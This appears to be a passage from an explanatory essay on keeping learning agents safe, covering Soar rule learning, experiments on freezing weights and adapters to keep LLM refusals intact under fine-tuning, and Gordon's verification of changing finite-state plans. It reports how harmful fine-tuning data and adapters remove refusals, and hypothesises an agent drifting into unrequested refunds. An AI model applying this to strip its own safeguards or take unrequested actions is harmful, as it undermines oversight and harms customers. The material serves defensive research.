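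Veres and Veres, in *Learning and Adaptation in Physical Agents*, stated more exactly what a fixed plan can guarantee. Their example is a robot lawnmower with modes such as mowing, watering and recharging. A fixed logical formula determines which modes may run together or follow one another, and learning tunes the controllers inside the modes. Each mode $f$ has a performance score $v(f)$ between −1 (dangerous) and 1 (very good). Veres and Veres prove that every active mode eventually scores above $1-\varepsilon$ if two things hold:

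- whenever a mode starts from a suitable condition, its score rises above $1-\varepsilon$ within a time limit and stays there;
- the agent never starts a mode from an unsuitable condition.

A walking robot, for instance, may adapt to a rucksack on its back if it starts upright but not if it starts on the floor, so it has to run a standing-up mode first.

The proof takes one sentence, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first assumption, which has to hold for whatever controller learning produces. The result concerns long-run performance and does not establish safety, which Veres and Veres define separately as a score above zero at every moment. A mower could satisfy the result and still cut through a flower bed while adapting.

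### Rules that people can read

Another early proposal was to have agents learn only in logical form. Its proponents, who contributed to the 2002 AAAI symposium, argued that reinforcement learning relies on emergence and is therefore a poor basis for safe agents. One of the methods they preferred, inductive logic programming, searches for readable rules that fit a set of examples. *Nandi Schoots’ paper on the safety properties of inductive logic programming* (2021), a notice from the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, describes a later comparison of this method with deep learning. Schoots and her co-authors found that inductive logic programming could satisfy many of the safety properties they examined, in the domains it suits.

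Someone can read a rule and still not foresee how it will affect the rest of the agent. Experiments on Blackbox, a program that plans tasks such as deliveries, show how this happens.

In *Learning Declarative Control Rules for Constraint-Based Planning*, Huang, Selman and Kautz had the Blackbox planner learn rules that narrow its search for a plan. The learner used optimal plans for small problems, treating each action in a plan as an example of when to act and many of the possible actions missing from the plan as examples of when not to. One rule it learned was not to unload a package from an aeroplane at an airport outside the package's goal city.

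This way of finding examples is noisy, because an action missing from one good plan can be necessary in another. The learner therefore checked its rules against each new plan and discarded any that the plan contradicted. It released the final set only after working through all the training problems, of which there were at most ten.

One delivery problem took 291 seconds to solve instead of 3,522, and a problem that Blackbox had failed to solve in two hours took seven seconds.

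In an experiment presented at the AAAI symposium, Blackbox learned search rules with the same kind of algorithm but used them almost immediately, and it solved far fewer problems. The symposium paper contrasted this with learning in a sandbox, where the agent learns away from its real work and uses the results only later. Its author wanted an agent to keep solving everything it could solve before, which is what most people expect of learning.

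Huang and colleagues warned that rules learned from too few examples could exclude every solution to some problem, though this didn't happen in their tests. The timing may matter because a planner already using such a rule may never produce the plan that would contradict it, while a plan made in a sandbox without the rule can expose it. This explanation is an inference from their warning, since no experiment compared the two procedures on the same problems.

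Blackbox meets the condition for producing only valid plans, but not for finding a plan at all. A learned rule can only remove candidate plans, so whatever the rules contain, any plan the program finds still obeys all the original constraints. For example, no package ever moves without a vehicle. But the fixed planner can't guarantee that the rules will leave a plan to find.

### How Soar turns solved problems into rules

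Soar, a general architecture for AI agents, lets learning change much more of the agent. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the architecture as a fixed set of task-independent building blocks that learn, store and apply an agent's knowledge. The agent's behaviour comes mainly from its rules, and Soar can write new ones through a process called chunking.

The manual page *Procedural Knowledge Learning* describes how a Soar agent learns new rules. When the agent's existing rules don't settle what to do next, Soar sets up a subproblem with its own working memory. Solving the subproblem produces a result that the original problem needed. Soar then traces back through the rules that contributed to the result and collects the facts about the original problem that they relied on. It replaces specific names and numbers with variables wherever the reasoning would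 have worked for others. Soar immediately adds a new rule of the form "if facts like these hold, produce this result", and the agent then skips the subproblem in similar situations.

Generalising well greatly reduces the number of rules an agent learns. With the same arithmetic agent, an older version of Soar learned 1,263 narrow rules, while the newer method learned eight.

By the manual's standard, the new rule is correct only if it produces exactly what the original reasoning would have produced. A rule is over-general if it can apply where that reasoning would never have occurred. This can happen when the original reasoning depended on something being absent. Suppose a shop assistant built on Soar works through a complaint, finds no sign of fraud in the subproblem's working memory, and approves a refund. Soar can't generally express "no sign of fraud turned up in the subproblem" as a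 fact about the original problem, so it leaves the condition out. The new rule then approves refunds for similar complaints without checking for fraud.

Other errors come from knowledge outside the rule. If the reasoning used a fact from long-term memory and the agent later changes that fact, the rule can keep producing the old answer. Soar can also omit from the rule the preferences that led it to choose one step over another, because it doesn't track them by default.

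Filters can block some of these faulty rules, but they take a lot of computation. Soar allows the risky kind of reasoning from absence by default because some agents couldn't learn any rules without it. Chunking is off by default, and a designer can turn it on for only certain kinds of subproblem. That limits where new rules come from, but a rule learned in a permitted subproblem can still fire in situations the designer didn't have in mind.

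A learned rule can make an agent perform worse even if it never causes outright failure. Tambe and Rosenbloom (1993), in *On Masking Effect*, studied a simulated robot that had to reach a destination while another robot chased it. In one case, the robot learned a route when it didn't know where its pursuer was. Later it did know, and planning again would have led it to avoid the area. The learned rule still applied, so the robot followed the old route and ran into the pursuer. It could still escape and hide, but it lost time.

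Such errors are hard to repair because the robot still reaches its destination, only late, so a repair process that waits for failures never starts. Listing every pursuer position that should disable the rule would take too much computation, and checking the long list would slow the robot down. Tambe and Rosenbloom instead attached warnings to learned rules. If the robot learned a route without knowing the pursuer's position and now knows it, the warning prompts the robot to consider planning a new route.

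### Freezing weights

The usual way to stop part of a neural network from learning is to freeze it, which means keeping its weights fixed while training changes the others. Researchers have tried to find and freeze the weights responsible for refusing harmful requests.

SPPFT, a method from 2025, froze a run of middle layers that seemed to recognise malicious requests. In its original tests, refusals largely survived training on ordinary instructions and on data with hidden triggers, which destroyed them when those layers were not frozen. Experiments from 2026 were less encouraging.

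In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B, a small model that already had safety training, on a further task while freezing different shares of the weights that mattered most for safety. They then tested the model with plain and disguised harmful requests.

| Weights frozen | Unsafe score after training (lower is better) |
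|---|---|
| None | 53.84 |
| 10% | 33.95 |
| 30% | 21.44 |
| 50% | 18.43 |
| 10%, in Kim and colleagues' new coordinates | 14.67 |

Freezing weights helps, but with half of them frozen the unsafe score was still about a third of what it was with none frozen. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the information behind refusals being spread over many weights, so training can still overwrite the part held in unfrozen weights.

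Their remedy is to describe the weights differently before choosing which to freeze. A position on a map can be given as distances north and east, or as distances along and across a particular street, and the second may need only one number to describe where a house is. Similarly, Kim and colleagues run the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and record the inputs to a layer as a matrix $H$. They then compute

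$$HH^\top = U\Sigma U^\top, \qquad \tilde{W} = WU.$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions these inputs use, ordered from most to least used, and $\tilde{W}$ is the layer's weight matrix $W$ rewritten in those directions. The method then measures how sensitive the model's refusals are to each entry of $\tilde{W}$, freezes the 10% of entries they are most sensitive to, and trains the rest. Freezing these entries protected refusals better than freezing half the original weights.

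In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried a harder case, in which the training data contain harmful examples. They trained six models on 100 such examples, which removed almost all refusals. To find where the damage mattered, they copied the original model's internal state into the damaged model, one layer at a time. Refusals came back abruptly at a certain depth, which was layer 15 of 32 in one comparison with Llama-3.1-8B.

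Freezing the layers up to that depth did not protect refusal, although it should have if refusal depended on those layers. After Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 layers and repeated the training, the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92–96% originally. The other five models refused at most 3%. When the researchers repeated the copying test on the new Llama model, refusals returned only at layers 27 and 28, so training had done its damage in the unfrozen layers.

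SPPFT's choice of layers was not effective either. Four models trained on harmful data with those layers frozen refused between 0% and 19% of requests, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well.

Freezing did make the answers milder. Across the six models, the share of responses that were not refusals but were still rated safe by an automatic judge rose from 7% to 30%, and about two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing also preserved many more refusals when harmful examples were rare. With 5% harmful examples in otherwise ordinary data, Llama still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, but with 15% it refused only 8–14%.

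This matters for an agent that trains on records of its own work. A few bad refunds among hundreds of good ones might do little harm if the right layers are frozen. But if those few make the agent slightly more willing to pay out, its next batch of records will contain more bad refunds, and freezing those layers could stop being enough to protect it. Lee and colleagues tested only single rounds of training, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

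### Adapters and localised training

An adapter is a small set of new weights that training adds beside the old ones. In the most common kind, LoRA, a layer that used to compute $Wx$ from its input $x$ computes

$$Wx + BAx,$$

where training changes only the small matrices $A$ and $B$. The owner can remove the adapter and get the original model back exactly, which makes adapters convenient for undoing an update.

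But while an adapter is in place, it can undo the original model's safety. Lee and colleagues used adapters in their main experiments, and refusals fell from over 90% to nearly zero even though every original weight kept its value. The added term $BAx$ can cancel or redirect whatever the frozen term $Wx$ contributes.

Some methods remove only the dangerous part of an adapter. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a method that estimates the directions in which safety training moved the model's weights. If an adapter's update departs too far from those directions, the method replaces the update with its projection onto them. Lee and colleagues instead tried removing the two strongest directions of an update. This restored refusals in four models after short training runs, but on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training recipe made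 this less effective.

In localised training, the trainer tries to determine in advance which weights will hold a capability. In gradient routing, for example, the trainer blocks some updates so that data on one subject change only a chosen group of weights, which the trainer can later delete or lock. *NeST* (2026) uses localisation to add safety. It finds the neurons most relevant to safety, groups those that behave alike, and trains one small shared update for each group while freezing everything else. This limits what safety training can disturb, but later ordinary training could still disturb the safety neurons or the layers around them.

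*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, trying to stop safety from depending on a few neurons. It freezes the neurons that matter most for safety, then gradually disables the most important ones so that training has to build substitutes elsewhere. The finished model has both the old safety neurons and the new ones, and attacks that switch off a few neurons no longer work. The extra neurons should help against damage in one part of the model, but they are a weaker defence against further training, which can change many parts at once.

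### What the agent can no longer learn

An assistant that can learn only greetings will never remember a known fraudster's address. Bryson and Hauser expected their agents to miss useful behaviours, as the monkeys do, and thought this was necessary for safety. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) says that freezing the weights that matter for safety likewise limits how well a neural network can adapt.

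It is less clear how much freezing layers limits adaptation. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with 5% harmful data, the model with frozen layers still learned its task. Its average prediction error (log loss) on new examples of the task fell from 1.94 to about 1.54. The experiment doesn't show how much better the model would have done with every layer trainable. Freezing probably limits learning only a little because a large network can learn the same task in many ways, though this flexibility also means that training can weaken refusals in many ways.

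A deeper objection to the whole approach is that a safety property may not belong to any one part. Bryson and Hauser describe an odd result with rhesus macaques. When fruit drops above a table and the monkeys can't see it land, they search under the table. Yet when experimenters show them where it landed, they look longer if it is on the ground than if it is on the table, which is a sign of surprise. The monkeys seem to expect the fruit to be on the table but don't use that expectation when they search.

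Cao and colleagues' weakened chat models had a similar gap between information and behaviour, because their internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues add that models with no safety training make this distinction almost as well. A designer who froze everything involved in recognising harmful requests could therefore keep that ability intact and still lose the refusals.

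This objection is much weaker when a fixed part makes the final decision on an action. Blackbox's original constraints apply to every plan, however it found the plan, and a refund tool that checks the mailbox does so for every payment. A frozen layer in the middle of a network doesn't make the final decision, because training elsewhere can change both its input and what later layers do with its output.

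## Changes to a finite-state plan that cannot break a safety property

A fixed part that makes the final decision can protect an agent, but that part can never improve. Gordon wanted agents to be able to rewrite the plan that governs their actions without losing the properties already proved about it. She proved that some kinds of change never break a property. For other changes, she wrote incremental verification algorithms, which recheck only what the change could have affected. She had introduced the idea of property-preserving learning in *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998).

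### A plan as a set of action sequences

Gordon's running example is a mission to another planet. A far rover collects samples and hands them to a relay rover, which carries them to a lander that sends data to Earth. Each agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, a finite set of states joined by transitions. Every transition has a condition, the set of actions that take the agent from one state to the next. The condition can include other agents' actions, because the agents watch one another. At each time step, every agent picks an action that its current state allows, sees what the others did, and moves to its next state.

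The lander's plan has three states:

| Lander's state | Lander's action | Next state if the relay rover receives | Next state if the relay rover delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Transmit | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Transmitting | Pause | Pausing | Transmitting |
| Receiving | Receive | Transmitting | Receiving |
| Pausing | Pause | Receiving | Transmitting |

The plan leaves some choices open. In its transmitting state, the lander may transmit or pause, and Gordon does not specify how it decides, though it might use a sensor reading. Leaving the choice open makes the proofs more useful, because they cover every choice the agent could make. A neural network could therefore make the choice, and keep learning, without affecting anything proved about the plan.

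In symbols, let $I$ be the set of states in which the plan $S$ may start, and let $M(v,w)$ be the set of actions that lead from state $v$ to state $w$. If no action leads from $v$ to $w$, this set is empty and there is no transition. The plan's language $\mathcal{L}(S)$ is the set of all endless action sequences $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ for which there are states $v_0, v_1, v_2, \ldots$ with

$$v_0 \in I \quad\text{and}\quad x_i \in M(v_i, v_{i+1}) \text{ for every } i.$$

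The sequences are endless because these agents have no final state and keep reacting to their surroundings.

### Two kinds of property and how to check them

An invariance property requires that something never happens. In the rover mission, for example, the relay rover must never deliver data while the lander transmits, because the lander would then receive new data while sending old data to Earth. Logicians write this as $\Box\neg p$, where $\Box$ means "always", $\neg$ means "not" and $p$ is the forbidden combination of actions.

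A response property requires that whenever a trigger $p$ occurs, a response $q$ eventually follows. In the mission, whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. The notation is $\Box(p \rightarrow \Diamond q)$, where $\Diamond$ means "eventually".

An observer can see an agent break an invariance property, because the forbidden action happens at a definite moment. But an observer can never establish that the agent has broken a response property, because the response might still come. A proof is therefore more useful for response properties, which ordinary testing can neither confirm nor refute.

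Gordon proves properties by model checking, which searches every state the plan can reach. For an invariance property, the checker begins at each starting state, follows every transition, and marks each state it visits to avoid searching it twice. If it finds a forbidden action in any reachable state, it reports an error. If it has searched every reachable state without finding one, the property holds. The search always ends because the number of states is finite.

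Response properties take more work to check, since the checker must determine whether the plan could delay the response forever. Any endless sequence in a finite plan must eventually loop. The checker therefore runs the plan alongside a small automaton that enters a "bad" state when the trigger occurs and leaves it when the response occurs. A second search then checks whether any reachable combination of a plan state and the bad state can lead back to itself. If one can, the agent could loop forever without responding.

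Model checking had already proved useful on real systems by then. Gordon mentions that a model checker found an error in a control system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes. The error would have made the vibrations worse.

In the rover example, she says most readers would find it difficult or impossible to tell by inspection whether the three plans together satisfy the two properties, even though the plans have only seven states in total. Her model checker confirmed that they satisfy both. In a typical exchange, when the far rover delivers and the lander transmits, the relay rover switches to its delivering state. As the table above shows, the same step moves the lander into its receiving state, where it can't transmit, so the two don't clash. On the next step, the relay rover hands over its samples and the lander takes them.

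### What learning can change

Gordon's agents learn by evolution. Before the mission, each agent breeds a population of random plans and picks the best one, which someone then verifies and repairs if necessary. During the mission, the agent makes one small change to its plan at a time, for instance because a part has broken. The proofs depend only on how a change affects the plan's transitions, not on the evolutionary method.

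There are four basic changes:

- delete a transition;
- add a transition;
- narrow a transition, by taking some actions out of its condition (Gordon calls this specialisation);
- widen a transition, by putting more actions into its condition (generalisation).

A combined move takes an action off one transition and puts it on another that leaves the same state. The agent can still take the same actions in that state, but the moved action now leads to a different next state. One such move, which Gordon calls "stay", redirects the action so that the agent remains in its current state. If the relay rover got stuck at the lander, for example, it could adopt a temporary plan that keeps it in its delivering state whatever happens.

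Gordon leaves out changes that only add or delete a state, because a state does not affect the allowed sequences until transitions connect it to the rest of the plan.

### Removing behaviour preserves every property

Suppose learning deletes or narrows a transition, turning the plan $S$ into $S'$. Take any action sequence that $S'$ allows. It follows a path through $S'$, and every step of that path was also possible in $S$, since the change only took things away. So $S$ allowed the same sequence, and

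$$\mathcal{L}(S') \subseteq \mathcal{L}(S).$$

If every sequence in the larger set satisfies $P$, so does every sequence in the smaller one. This holds regardless of the size of the plan or the content of $P$, so it applies to invariance properties, response properties and any other condition on individual action sequences.

An agent that has only lost options therefore needs no new approval if the old one was based on a proof about everything it could do. This does not hold for an approval based on tests, because they measured what the agent tended to do when it still had those options. If the shop's email assistant can no longer ask the customer a question, for example, it might issue more unrequested refunds than before.

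The result for response properties is surprising, because deleting a step in the plan between a trigger and its response would seem to prevent the response and so break the property.

Suppose the assistant's plan is to read a complaint, look up the order, reply, and start again, and the property is that every complaint eventually gets a reply. Learning deletes the transition from looking up the order to replying, which removes every endless sequence that used this transition from the language. The plan can now only read a complaint and look up the order before it stops. The language contains only endless sequences, so it excludes this finite one, and no sequence in the language has an unanswered complaint.

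The assistant carries out its plan one step at a time, so it can read the complaint, look up the order, and then have no permitted move, which would leave a real customer waiting. The guarantee has its ordinary meaning only if the changed plan has no dead ends. When every reachable state has a next step, anything the agent has done so far is the beginning of some endless sequence in $\mathcal{L}(S')$, and the response comes in that sequence.

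Gordon assumes that the learner keeps plans free of such gaps. One of her changes, removing an action from all of a state's outgoing transitions at once, helps prevent them because the plan still specifies what to do next whatever the other agents do. She also says that the learner must check that $\mathcal{L}(S')$ is not empty, but gives no efficient way to do so. The check is needed because a plan that allows nothing satisfies every property. Blackbox's learned search rules could likewise leave it without a plan.

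### Adding or redirecting behaviour

Adding or widening a transition, by contrast, can only enlarge the plan's language, and the old proof covers none of the new sequences. For example, adding a reachable transition whose condition is $p$ breaks the invariance property $\Box\neg p$. Not every addition is harmful, but knowing that a change was an addition is not enough to rule out harm.

Combined moves can create new sequences without allowing new actions. Suppose the action $a$ used to lead from state $v_1$ to $v_2$, learning redirects it to $v_3$, and the plan already had some transition from $v_1$ to $v_3$. Gordon proves that a move of this kind preserves every invariance property.

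1. Follow any path through the changed plan from a starting state. Every step on it is either an old step or the redirected one.
2. If the path uses the redirected step, it has reached $v_1$. The old plan could get from $v_1$ to $v_3$ as well, by the transition that was already there. So every state on the new path was reachable before.
3. Each state allows the same actions as before, because $a$ was already possible in $v_1$.
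4. So no action has become reachable that was not reachable already. If $p$ was unreachable, it still is, and $\Box\neg p$ holds.

The same steps cover "stay", where $v_3$ is $v_1$ itself and was obviously reachable.

The converse of the theorem also holds. If a kind of move can make a new action $p$ reachable, for instance by creating a transition into a state that the agent could never enter before, then the property $\Box\neg p$ can be true before the move and false after it, so this kind of move isn't guaranteed to preserve every invariance property. Combined moves are therefore safe for all invariance properties exactly when they make nothing newly reachable.

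None of the combined moves is guaranteed safe for response properties. In Gordon's example, the plan must ensure that every $a$ is eventually followed by $d$. Before learning, taking $a$ in state 2 moves the agent to state 3, and $d$ follows. Learning then applies "stay", so $a$ leaves the agent in state 2. The plan now allows the sequence $b, a, a, a, \ldots$, in which $d$ never occurs. Her general theorem is that if a kind of change can introduce a new sequence that ends by repeating forever, it is not guaranteed safe for response properties. Every kind of combined move can introduce such a sequence.

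Staying put is cautious when an agent must satisfy invariance properties, but an agent that waits forever violates every property that requires it to move on.

The table sets out which kinds of change are safe without a recheck. The last column is for agents that keep separate plans.

| Change | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Either property, separate plans combined |
|---|---|---|---|
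| Delete or narrow a transition, or remove an action from a state | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Add or widen a transition | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Redirect an action along an existing transition | Safe | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Redirect an action so that the agent stays put | Safe | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Redirect an action along a new transition to another state | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

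Gordon considers the results for invariance especially valuable, because these properties are very common and many important applications need no others.

### When several agents learn separately

The rovers and the lander could all use one joint plan. The lander, which has the most powerful computer, would maintain the plan and send it to the others. The results for a single plan then apply directly. If each agent keeps and changes its own plan, someone has to combine the plans to find out what the group might do.

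A state of the combined plan is a list with one state for each agent, such as (collecting, receiving, transmitting) for the far rover, the relay rover and the lander. A joint action can move the group from one list of states to another only if every agent's own plan permits its part of the move:

$$M\big((v_1,\ldots,v_n),(w_1,\ldots,w_n)\big) = M_1(v_1,w_1)\cap\cdots\cap M_n(v_n,w_n).$$

Removing behaviour is still safe. Shrinking one of the sets on the right cannot enlarge the intersection, so the group can do nothing new. Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, so that it can only pause in its transmitting state. Both mission properties still hold, and nobody has to combine the plans again to check. Any number of agents could restrict themselves this way without consulting one another. The mission may still fail, since neither property requires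 any data to reach Earth.

Now suppose the lander's transmitter works, and the lander learns a "stay" move instead. Before the change, the lander moved to its receiving state after transmitting while the relay rover received. After the change, it stays in its transmitting state. In a single plan, this kind of change preserves every invariance property. But in the combined plan, as Gordon points out, it makes a new joint state reachable. The tables show what happens next.

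The group starts in (collecting, receiving, transmitting). The far rover delivers, the relay rover receives and the lander transmits. As before, the relay rover moves to its delivering state. The lander used to move to its receiving state at this point, but now it stays in its transmitting state, and the group is in (delivering, delivering, transmitting). On the next step the relay rover must deliver and the lander may transmit, which is the forbidden combination.

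The relay rover and the lander can also stay in these states forever, because the relay rover's plan keeps it delivering as long as the lander transmits, and the lander's plan keeps it transmitting as long as the relay rover delivers. The lander then never receives anything, even though the far rover has delivered its samples, so one redirected action breaks the response property too.

The proof for a single plan was sound, but it doesn't apply here because the lander's plan never ruled out the forbidden combination. The first row of its table has always allowed the lander to transmit while the relay rover delivers. The two plans together prevented this by keeping the agents from being in those states at the same time. A group of agents can therefore have a safety property that none of them has alone.

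Widening one agent's transition can also add a new transition to the combined plan, which is worse than widening an existing one. Suppose one agent's transition requires an action that another agent's transition excludes. The intersection of the two conditions is empty, so the combined plan has no such transition. If the first agent widens its condition to include an action that the other accepts, a new joint transition appears, and it may lead to joint states that the group could not reach before.

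Gordon gives a real-world example from New York in 1991. The local electricity companies were overloaded, and AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the grid. By her account, this caused a local power overload that cut off AT&T's own power. Its regional communications network failed, then the national one, and the breakdown spread to air traffic control. People made that adaptation, but she expected software agents to make such changes increasingly often.

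### Rechecking only what changed

When a change is not guaranteed to preserve the safety property, someone has to verify the plan again. Rechecking the whole plan after each small change wastes most of the effort. In her interview with MIRI, Gordon gave the example of a rule that tells an agent to move from location 3 to location 4. If learning changes the 4 to a 6, the parts of the plan that do not depend on that rule do not need to be rechecked.

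Her algorithms save work in three ways, and the saving depends on how much is known about the change.

The simplest way to save computation when combining the plans is to keep a stored copy of the old combined plan and update only the entries that changed. If the lander changes what one joint action does in one of its states, only the joint states that include this lander state need updating, and only for this action. With three agents of 45 states each and 12 joint actions, the combined plan has $45^3 \times 12 = 1{,}093{,}500$ entries, and the change affects at most $45^2 = 2{,}025$ of them.

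The checker can also start its search from the affected joint states that the earlier check reached. It follows only the changed action from those states at first, then searches onwards as usual. It can skip everything before the change, because the change does not affect that part of the search.

For an invariance property, the search can also stop at any state the earlier check visited, because everything reachable from there has already passed. It can't stop there for a response property, because the agent may now reach that state after a trigger that hasn't yet been followed by its response, a case the earlier check would not have covered.

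Starting in the middle works for invariance properties, where order does not matter, and for properties that require something to happen later, such as "every trigger is followed by a response". Gordon makes no such claim for properties that require something to have happened earlier, such as "every response is preceded by a trigger". The shop owner's rule against unrequested refunds is one of these, because a customer's request must come before every refund. Deleting behaviour would preserve the rule, but she could not rely on this shortcut after other changes.

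The fastest algorithms do no searching. They apply when learning adds actions $z$ to one transition that already allowed actions $y$ in a single plan, including a joint plan that several agents share. For an invariance property, the algorithm looks up whether the earlier check reached the state where this transition starts. If it did not, the change is harmless. If it did, the algorithm checks whether $z$ contains a forbidden action. This always gives the right answer because adding actions to an existing transition makes no new states reachable, so only the actions in $z$ can have become possible.

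For a response property, the algorithm accepts the change if it meets two conditions:

- no action in $z$ is a trigger;
- if every action in $y$ is a response, then every action in $z$ is a response too.

These conditions are enough for the following reason. In any sequence that the widened plan allows, we can replace each new action on this transition with an old action from $y$, choosing a non-response if $y$ contains one. The old plan allowed the resulting sequence, so every trigger in it gets a response. Restoring the new actions adds no triggers. It also removes no responses, because either the old action was not a response or the new one is also a response.

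This speed comes with false alarms. The test rejects every new trigger, even if the plan would always respond to it. It also rejects a change that removes one response, even if another comes later on the path. Gordon suggests running a slower algorithm whenever the quick test rejects a change, which would correct the false alarms and keep the speed for changes that pass.

### The half-billion-fold speedup

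Gordon timed these methods on a Sun workstation, using random plans for three agents and 12 joint actions. The times below are averages over 30 runs with 45 states per agent. Where the agents have separate plans, the times include recombining them.

| Change | Property | Full recheck | Fastest incremental recheck | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry changed in one of three separate plans | Invariance | 0.40 seconds | 0.0018 seconds | About 230 times |
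| One entry changed in one of three separate plans | Response | 0.77 seconds | 0.093 seconds | About 8 times |
| One transition widened in a joint plan | Invariance | 0.21 seconds | 0.000002 seconds | About 100,000 times |
| One transition widened in a joint plan | Response | 2,871 seconds | 0.000006 seconds | About 480 million times |

The claimed half-billion-fold speedup comes from the last row, where a full recheck took about 48 minutes and the quick test took six millionths of a second.

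However, the full recheck finds every error, while the quick test only accepts or rejects a change. There were 12,553 errors per run on average in this experiment, and the full recheck runs a separate search for each bad state, so it takes a very long time on plans with many errors. When it found no errors, as in the second row, it took 0.77 seconds on plans of the same size. The quick test would be roughly 130,000 times faster than that, which is a fairer guide to what an agent gains when it only needs to know whether a change is acceptable. A full search that stopped at the first error would have been a better comparison, but Gordon reports no timings for one.

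In this experiment, the incremental search that finds every error took 2,424 seconds. This was only slightly faster than the full recheck, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 1% level. In Gordon's analysis, the worst-case running time of the incremental searches grows at the same rate as that of a full recheck, because a change near the start of a plan can affect nearly everything after it.

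The quick test for response properties also gave wrong answers half the time with 45-state agents, all of them false alarms, and a third of the time with 25-state agents. Gordon argues that the test's speed makes up for this, because an agent can try changes until the test accepts one and still finish long before a full recheck of a single change would. This works if the agent has plenty of acceptable alternatives, but less well if it needs a particular change, such as a way round a broken part, that the test wrongly rejects.

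The starting plans were also artificial. Gordon removed every trigger from them so that they would satisfy the response properties at the outset. Nothing in such a plan ever calls for a response, so the false-alarm rate could be quite different for a plan in which triggers and responses occur all the time.

She did apply the methods to more purposeful agents. She implemented the rover mission with three agents that took turns learning, and reported significant speedups. In another program, two agents played a board game while one evolved its strategy, and a checker looked for a certain kind of cycle in the play. The plans and changes there differed slightly from those in the theorems, and she took the early results as a sign that the approach could extend to other applications.

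### How far the guarantees reach

The proofs that certain kinds of change are safe hold for plans of any size, but they all assume that someone has verified the original plan. Verification runs into state explosion, because each extra agent multiplies the number of joint states. Ten agents with 45 states each would have about $3 \times 10^{16}$. Gordon notes that other researchers had checked a system with $10^{120}$ states by using methods that avoid listing them. But many of these methods apply only to certain systems, few are fully automatic, and none was designed for plans that learn. In the MIRI interview, she called the plans in her own experiments tiny compared with what agents would typically use in the real world.

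The properties concern only actions and their order. "Never deliver while the lander transmits" contains no reference to data loss, so a person has to judge whether following the rule prevents it. This can be awkward when the same action is harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. In Weld and Etzioni's disk example, deleting a file is fine if there is a copy on tape. Gordon's framework could express this only if the plan treated "delete a file that has a copy" and "delete a file that has no copy" as separate actions, and the agent would then have to tell them apart correctly.

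"Eventually" is also a weak requirement, because a lander that receives the samples after a hundred years satisfies the response property. Gordon acknowledges that her approach does not handle deadlines, or plans in which chance determines the next state. She also assumes that agents make one change at a time and take turns learning. It was an open question whether to recheck a batch of changes one by one or all together.

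The combined plan assumes that all agents act in step and see the relevant actions of the others. The rover mission depends heavily on this assumption, because each agent chooses its next state based on what the others just did. If dust hid the lander's transmission from the relay rover, the two could enter a pair of states that the combined plan does not allow, and the proof would not cover what they did next.

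Most of the agents described earlier have no such plan to verify, and rechecking a neural network requires other ways of reusing an old proof. But a designer could put a finite-state plan around a language model and let the model choose only among the actions that the current state allows. The shop's assistant could word its emails freely, while the plan would allow a refund only after a request that the mailbox had confirmed. Learning could then remove actions from the plan without a recheck, but changes that add actions would have to pass one.

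A simple invariance rule can be enforced without any of this, because a run-time check can block a forbidden action when the agent tries to take it. Gordon objected in the original paper that such a check gives no assurance that the plan is still good once the action is blocked. She later preferred run-time checks, and the two-layer design for groups of robots that she proposed in the MIRI interview reflects this. The lower layer is a controller modelled on physical forces, which pulls a disturbed formation back into shape without working out the best possible repair. The upper layer is a monitor that provides strict guarantees where the task needs them.

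## Rechecking a neural network after its weights change

Gordon's shortcuts work because a small change to a finite-state plan affects only a few of its transitions. A neural network has no list of transitions. One training step usually changes every weight a little, and any weight may affect any output. But in a small network, one can calculate how far a given change in the weights could move the output. If the old proof left enough margin for that movement, it may still hold.

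### Proving something about a network

To verify a network $N$ is to prove that its output satisfies a condition for every input in some region $\phi$. If the condition is an upper limit $c$, the claim is

$$N(x) \le c \quad \text{for every } x \in \phi.$$

The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so no amount of testing can cover it.

Researchers often test verification methods on ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network takes five numbers as input and picks one of five advisories, such as "no conflict" or "turn left strongly". One standard property gives a range for each input and requires that the network never advise "no conflict" within those ranges. For image classifiers, the usual property is that tiny changes to a particular picture never alter the label the network gives it.

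The simplest way to prove a property is with interval bounds. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and in most of these networks then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The verifier starts with the range of each input and computes the range of each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. For example, if a single neuron computes $y = 2x + 0.5$ and $x$ is between 0 and 2, the output is between 0.5 and 4.5, which proves that it stays within a limit of 5.

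In larger networks, interval bounds are often too wide, because they ignore the connections between neurons. Take

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Each term can reach 1, so the interval bound on their sum is 2. But the terms are never positive at the same time, and the true maximum is 1. If the limit is 1.5, the bound can't prove that the sum stays within the limit, even though it does.

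The verifier can resolve this by splitting the region into cases. When $x \ge 0$, the second term is zero and $y = x$, which is at most 1. When $x < 0$, the first term is zero and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1, so the property holds. A verifier keeps splitting unresolved cases until they all pass or it finds a real counterexample. With $k$ ReLU neurons it may need $2^k$ cases, so choosing well which neuron to split first can save a lot of time.

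### Updates that need no new proof

The neuron $y = 2x + 0.5$ has a maximum of 4.5 and a limit of 5, which leaves a slack of 0.5. Suppose learning changes the weight by $\Delta w$ and the bias by $\Delta b$. Since $x$ is at most 2,

$$(2 + \Delta w)x + 0.5 + \Delta b \;\le\; 4.5 + 2|\Delta w| + |\Delta b|.$$

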